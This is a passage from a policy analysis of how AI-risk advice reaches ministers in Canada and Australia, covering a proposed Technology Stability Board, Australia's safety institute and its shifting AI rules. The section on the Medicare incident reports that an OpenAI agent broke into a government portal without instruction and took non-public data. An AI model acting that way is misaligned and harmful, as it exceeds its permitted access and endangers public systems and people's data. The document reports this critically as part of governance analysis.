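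By November he could explain the alignment problem in his own words, and fairly well for a politician speaking without notes. Asked about the frontier of AI at a press conference in Vancouver, he called the problem "a real concern" and said that people expect a system to do one thing but it "goes rogue" and does another. Jäger (2026), in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, also quotes him as saying that the proposed Technology Stability Board would let countries cooperate on testing, evaluating and releasing models and on reporting incidents. On 3 December he told reporters that the board needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

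It is not clear who gave them the idea. Carney may not have needed an adviser, because he chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. Others had proposed adapting that board's model to technology. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Ontario, suggested a Digital Stability Board several years ago. In 2023 Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for a "Geotechnology Stability Board" for AI. Solomon was then publisher of GZERO Media, which Bremmer's consultancy owns, so he had probably heard of their proposal. Carney launched the new National Council two weeks after he first raised the board, so the council cannot have suggested it as a body, but Bengio or another member could have done so earlier.

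If this account is right, Carney saw the problem as urgent because of the technical warnings and drew on his own experience for the remedy. Recasting a warning usually weakens it, but here it may have helped, because a prime minister who has spent years on systemic risk in banking can quickly see why a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention.

The comparison with banking also has a serious weakness, because a technology board would have few members with the power to apply its standards. The Financial Stability Board cannot force anyone to adopt the standards it agrees, but its members, which include central banks and financial regulators, apply them at home using powers they already have. The safety institutes of Canada, Britain and Australia could not carry out a common testing standard unless the companies agreed. Canada could improve its own position by giving its institute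 or its new digital regulator the power to demand access to models.

The Financial Stability Board's history is not entirely encouraging either. Governments set up its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999, but it failed to prevent the 2008 crisis, and they created the stronger board only afterwards.

An international board might win the cooperation of American developers that could ignore a Canadian law. The idea is also close enough to Burnham's plans for the G20 that the two governments could combine them. Putting off domestic rules in the meantime would be a mistake for Canada, because such negotiations can take years.

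### Can Canada's scientists reach ministers?

Canada has an unusual number of leading AI scientists, and ministers do hear from the most senior of them. Bengio has testified to parliament and receives public money for his research, and Solomon has repeatedly cited Bengio's work when answering questions about catastrophic risk. Mila, Bengio's research institute, and Mona Nemer, the Chief Science Advisor, also have their own routes to ministers.

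The National Council also gives some of them a route to the prime minister. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 13 members, including Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reports that Carney will take an active part in setting the agenda, particularly where departments' responsibilities overlap. AI risk is one such area, since the safety institute belongs to ISED while the national cyber agency has access to Mythos.

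Bengio and Hadfield will have to compete for Carney's attention. Judging by the descriptions in *Federal government launches new national AI council* (BNN Bloomberg and Nichols, 2026), seven of the council's 13 members come mainly from business, investment or consulting. They include Jordan Jacobs, co-founder of a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The council's other tasks include speeding up the use of AI and helping Canadian companies become "national champions". Jody Thomas, a former national security adviser, may be a useful ally to Bengio and Hadfield because she knows how to present an uncertain threat to a prime minister.

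Relying so heavily on Bengio is risky even if he is right. Apart from his financial interest, he chairs the scientific report that the government would use to check his advice. The strategy names Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton as the founders of Canadian AI. Hinton shares Bengio's fear of losing control of AI, but Sutton thinks such fears are overblown and would welcome machines that surpass people. A minister who has heard only Bengio knows that the danger is serious, but not how strong the opposing arguments are.

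Bengio's prominence also affects what ministers think the solution is. Solomon said in Vancouver that to solve the alignment problem, "you've got to build better AI", and gave Bengio's project as an example. Bengio hopes to build a system designed so that it cannot go rogue. Even if he succeeds, other developers may not use it if it makes their products slower or less capable. At the committee in 2024, he also asked for legal duties on those developers. The government has funded his research but has so far left out the duties, which companies were more likely to oppose.

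Less famous scientists have much weaker routes. They can answer a 30-day consultation, or speak to parliamentary committees, which have seldom had much influence in Canada. A researcher at the safety institute has to rely on ISED's officials to pass a finding up to one of two ministers. The main thing Canada lacks is people inside government who can judge such a finding and turn it into a proposal. The Prime Minister has promised the council a small team in the Privy Council Office. Hiring two or three people with a background in AI research for that team would be a cheap start.

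## Australia: from proposed mandatory rules to an AI safety institute

Australia proposed binding rules for AI in September 2024, dropped them in December 2025 in favour of a safety institute, and promised a different set in November 2026. The Labor Party governed throughout, with Anthony Albanese as prime minister, so a change of government cannot explain any of these decisions.

### The expert group

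In January 2024, after a public consultation, the government reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments from AI companies were not enough to prevent harm. Ed Husic, the industry minister, then appointed a temporary AI Expert Group to advise his department. Its 12 members first met on 2 February, and their term ended on 30 June.

About half the members listed in *New artificial intelligence expert group* (Husic, 2024) were lawyers, including Kimberlee Weatherall, Jeannie Paterson and Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner. Toby Walsh and Simon Lucey were AI researchers, and Bill Simpson-Young ran the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that works on responsible AI. Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency, also sat on the panel overseeing what became the International AI Safety Report, so the group had a direct link to research on severe risks. Judging by the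 official descriptions, no member worked mainly on loss of control or for a company that builds frontier models.

The government asked the group for advice on "immediate work to develop options for mandatory guardrails", according to the terms of reference quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024). The government used "guardrails" to mean duties that companies must meet before harm occurs, and it asked the group how to write these rules rather than whether Australia needed them.

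Accounts differ on how much of the resulting proposal was the group's work. ADM+S, a research centre with three members in the group, credits the group with leading the development in *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024). The department lists the group's advice alongside earlier consultations and talks with industry, academics and other agencies. The centre has a reason to emphasise its members' part, and a department usually presents policy as its own.

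### What Husic's department proposed

*Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) set out ten guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. The guardrails covered testing, transparency and accountability.

Officials proposed two categories of high-risk AI. The first covered systems whose uses are known or foreseeable, such as software that screens job applicants. An organisation would have to consider the possible harm to people's rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups and cultures, and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm could be.

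The second category was for general-purpose models so capable that nobody can foresee all their uses. Officials argued that by the time a particular harm from such a model can be foreseen, it may be too late to prevent. They asked the public whether to define these models by the computation used to train them, with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations as possible thresholds, or by other means such as the advice of a scientific panel. A computation threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of the training run, not what the model can do. A panel could judge abilities directly, but companies would be less certain whether the rules applied to them.

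The department offered three ways to put the guardrails into law. The last column is an assessment of how each might have affected frontier models.

| Option | Change to the law | Likely effect on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | Add the guardrails to existing rules, one field at a time | A general-purpose model could fall between regulators |
| Framework | Pass one law with common definitions and amend existing laws to match | Clearer duties, but existing regulators would need new expertise |
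| Whole of economy | Pass an Australian AI Act | One set of duties for every developer |

The proposal also described loss of control. Officials wrote that AI agents might not stay within the limits people set for them, and that the likelihood and severity of this were unclear because researchers had done little to assess it. The department had kept both the term "loss of control" and the uncertainty when it passed on the warning. Officials gave the subject one short paragraph and spent several pages on discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that had already happened, which was a defensible balance in 2024.

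The consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) counts 275 submissions published by 17 October. In one of them, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed with the government that Australia's existing laws and enforcement were not fit for purpose. In November a Senate committee on AI recommended the third option, a law for the whole economy.

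### Why the government changed course

Husic lost his job on 12 May 2025 in a reshuffle driven by Labor's factions, not by AI. His successor, Tim Ayres, could read what officials had told Husic because he belonged to the same government. Peter Kyle could not read the equivalent advice when he took over in Britain, because the government had changed.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause the mandatory guardrails. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had asked it for ways to raise productivity. In its interim report the Commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. It wanted the government first to finish looking for gaps in existing law, then to fix them without singling out AI where possible, and to write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. Husic's department had cited a 2023 Commission inquiry to support basing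 the guardrails on risk, so both sides could claim some support from the Commission.

Business groups mostly wanted the government to rely on existing law. The Australian Council of Trade Unions wanted employers to reach agreements with their staff before introducing AI. Husic, by then a backbencher, called publicly for an AI Act. Most of this argument was about jobs, investment and consumer protection, and very little was about loss of control over AI.

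Ayres and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced a safety institute on 25 November 2025. Their *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* described the institute's purpose as evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. The National AI Plan followed on 2 December and did not include the mandatory guardrails. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that each regulator would stay responsible for AI harms in its own field and that the institute would advise regulators and ministers.

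Ayres told reporters that any rules made then would "unquestionably be out of date" in six or twelve months, whereas an institute could keep learning. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical standards into a statute, but a much weaker one against a general duty to test models or report incidents, because parliament would not have to rewrite such a duty for each new model.

The announcement drew support from people who disagreed about regulation. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* that Microsoft, trade unions and academics all welcomed the institute. She also writes that the institute would ensure businesses did not break AI rules, but it has no power to do so. Readers could easily have thought the government had created a regulator.

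The government later told the Senate committee, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response*, that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Jay, who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, wrote in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that he was glad the government was setting up an institute, as he had recommended. But he complained that the government's response left out what he considered the two most important categories of risk.

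### Two bodies of expert advice

On the guardrails as a whole, the government seems to have preferred the Commission's expert advice to the expert group's. There is no sign that the group's advice failed to reach ministers. Its work fed into a public government paper, hundreds of people commented on the paper, and a Senate committee endorsed the strictest option. The Commission then publicly gave contrary advice, and ministers followed most of it.

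Husic's department asked a group of lawyers, ethicists and technologists how to design mandatory rules, while Chalmers asked economists how to make the country more productive. Neither body's answer is surprising, because a minister who chooses the question and the people who answer it partly determines the advice, as Marciano and Craft's idea of managing an advisory system would suggest.

The record on frontier models is less clear. Looking for gaps in existing law works well for discrimination in hiring, where there are already laws, a regulator and a record of complaints, but no Australian regulator was responsible for AI systems that escape their developers' control. Husic's department had put the most capable models in a separate category because their risks are hard to foresee. When the government dropped both categories, its main response to frontier models was an institute that could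 study them but could not require anything of their developers.

Ministers may have considered that difference in private. In July 2026 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released some of the papers under freedom of information law as *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). Officials cleared the first submission on 24 November 2025, the day before the announcement, and asked Ayres only to note how they planned to set up the institute. They had already given his office a draft media release and talking points. The decision to create the institute came earlier, probably in cabinet papers, which remain closed.

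The readable parts of that submission and of another from February 2026 refer to "emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms" but never mention loss of control. Officials blacked out large sections as internal deliberation, cabinet material or matters of national security, and those sections may mention it. The brief that Ayres received when he took over in May 2025 would be better evidence, because he had not yet chosen between the expert group and the Commission. On current evidence, ministers weighed the case for general AI rules and rejected it. It is unclear whether anyone put the separate case for rules on frontier models to Ayres.

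### How the institute advises ministers

The February submission describes the institute as a branch of the industry department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. Officials addressed it to Charlton and copied it to Ayres. The head of the division cleared both submissions, so a warning from the institute's researchers would normally need approval from their branch head and the division head before it reached even an assistant minister. In Britain, by contrast, AISI's directors can write to the prime minister.

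The institute was to have four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks, which tracks new developments and harms.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation, which tests advanced systems.
- AI Risk Advisory, which advises agencies and regulators and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
- AI Regulatory Engagement, which handles requests from the rest of government and checks whether regulators have acted on known risks.

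Only one of the four teams does technical testing, and the other three spend much of their time gathering information or passing it on. That suits a small country that cannot test everything itself. The team that follows up with regulators is a particularly good idea, because it would show whether a warning was acted on, rejected or forgotten.

The arrangements for informing the public are weaker. The institute's findings reach business and the public mainly through the National AI Centre, which is in the same department and helps companies adopt AI. Officials chose the centre because it already had the contacts. Its staff will have to turn findings about risk into guidance for the same companies they are encouraging to use the technology, and they could easily understate the risks when they do.

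The institute has continuing funding of A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, but it started slowly. Officials told Ayres that it would be able to test frontier models by 30 April 2026. On 25 May, when Australia signed its agreement with AISI, the *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) still described the institute as "currently being established".

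That agreement also covers joint research and, according to the UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, tracking new developments in frontier AI. It is more useful to Australia than the similar understanding reached with Canada on 5 March, because AISI tests models before their release. But the companies that allow this testing may object if AISI passes on everything it finds.

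The institute's first publication came out in August. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes it as a framework for managing the risks that arise when different organisations' AI agents interact. The department had commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, whose chief executive had sat on the expert group, so at least one of the group's members still had a route into government. By 12 August, when GovTech Review covered the publication, OpenAI's security staff had recorded that one of the company's agents had broken into an Australian government website.

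### The Medicare warning

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, then hacked into the statistics portal for Medicare, the Australian public health insurance scheme run by Services Australia. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. This was a small, real case of misalignment, because nobody had told the agent to break in.

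Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds some later steps from the Guardian's reporting.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the incident |
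| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff read the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have been told |
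| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

The warning reached Albanese's office 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. The news then took nine days to pass through the government to Albanese's office. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the break-in. Albanese told the company he was disappointed by the delay, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

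The nine-day delay arose because OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia's staff checked and fixed it as they would any other. This case was unusual because an AI system had found the weakness and used it without being told to. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), concluded that the government's procedures worked for malicious cyber activity but were not designed for novel incidents like this one. Because officials weren't sure whether the incident was novel, they did not consider the wider policy questions early.

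This is recasting, and OpenAI and Services Australia both contributed to it, though neither seemed to want to hide the point. The government's AI specialists could have told Albanese's office why the incident mattered, but they learned of it no sooner than his office did.

Outsiders had spotted the problem months before. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, which appeared by April 2026, argued that AI incidents did not fit any of the hazards in the national crisis framework, each of which has a minister and a plan. The rapid review says, "Incidents of this nature were warnings months ago and are a reality now." The government had said in the National AI Plan that it was looking at how AI harms fitted the framework, but it had not finished acting on the warning when the incident came.

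Parliament got answers quickly. According to Lexie White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a joint committee on AI on 5 or 6 October, and Anthropic also appeared. The emails and texts came out on 23 November because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. Craft and Halligan's view that the Australian parliament can influence policy through its committees seems right here, at least after something has gone wrong.

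### A law after all

Albanese had started to change course before he knew about the break-in. On 15 July 2026 he announced an Office of AI in his own department and a set of Australian Standards for AI, with legislation due in early 2027. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, the plans included rules on data centres' energy use and payment for artists and writers whose work AI companies use. The following week ministers listed their AI safety priorities. The first one listed in GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) is a legal duty of care for digital services.

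Frontier models became much more prominent after September. On 10 November Albanese promised binding safety and security standards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia and a regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Lexie White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that companies would have to assess risks and publish their safety frameworks. The new proposal is narrower than the 2024 one but stricter for the companies it covers.

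| | September 2024 proposal | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, possibly including all advanced general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Main duties | Testing, transparency and accountability | Independent evaluation, security controls during development and use, rapid reporting of incidents |
| Enforcement | Three options | A new regulator that can impose large penalties |
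| Where it came from | Public consultation and the expert group | The planned AI standards, then the Medicare incident |
| Status in December 2026 | Dropped | Announced, with a bill expected in 2027 |

The requirement for security controls during development matters because the agent that hacked the portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered it. The new duties also avoid most of Ayres's 2025 objection, since they require companies to be tested and to report, and leave the technical detail to a regulator that can update it.

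On the same day, Albanese accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists the safety institute among the bodies that took part, which makes the review the clearest public example of the institute's advice reaching a prime minister. Several recommendations are only to consider or explore something, so accepting them commits the government to little. One names "misaligned behaviour" as something companies might have to report, a term that does not appear in the readable parts of the institute's founding papers.

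The review also recommends exploring staff exchanges with frontier AI companies and encouraging those companies to do research in Australia, partly to gain more leverage over them. Exchanges would bring in scarce knowledge, but the companies could also gain leverage over the government. For example, a government that had persuaded OpenAI to open a laboratory in Sydney would find it harder to fine the company.

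In Australia, ministers listened to long-term warnings after the Medicare incident, probably because it was an example of what the warnings described. Craft and Howlett's theory had given some reason to doubt that an incident would have this effect. An ordinary cyberattack would have led to routine security fixes, but after this incident officials could describe misalignment to ministers as something that had already happened to Medicare.

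In December 2025 ministers thought existing laws were enough, but 11 months later the same ministers were promising a regulator. Better briefing may have helped, but the larger change was that the harm had affected an Australian government website. The officials who draft the bill will have to define a frontier AI company. Husic's department asked a similar question in 2024, when it proposed thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and the officials can start with the submissions it received.
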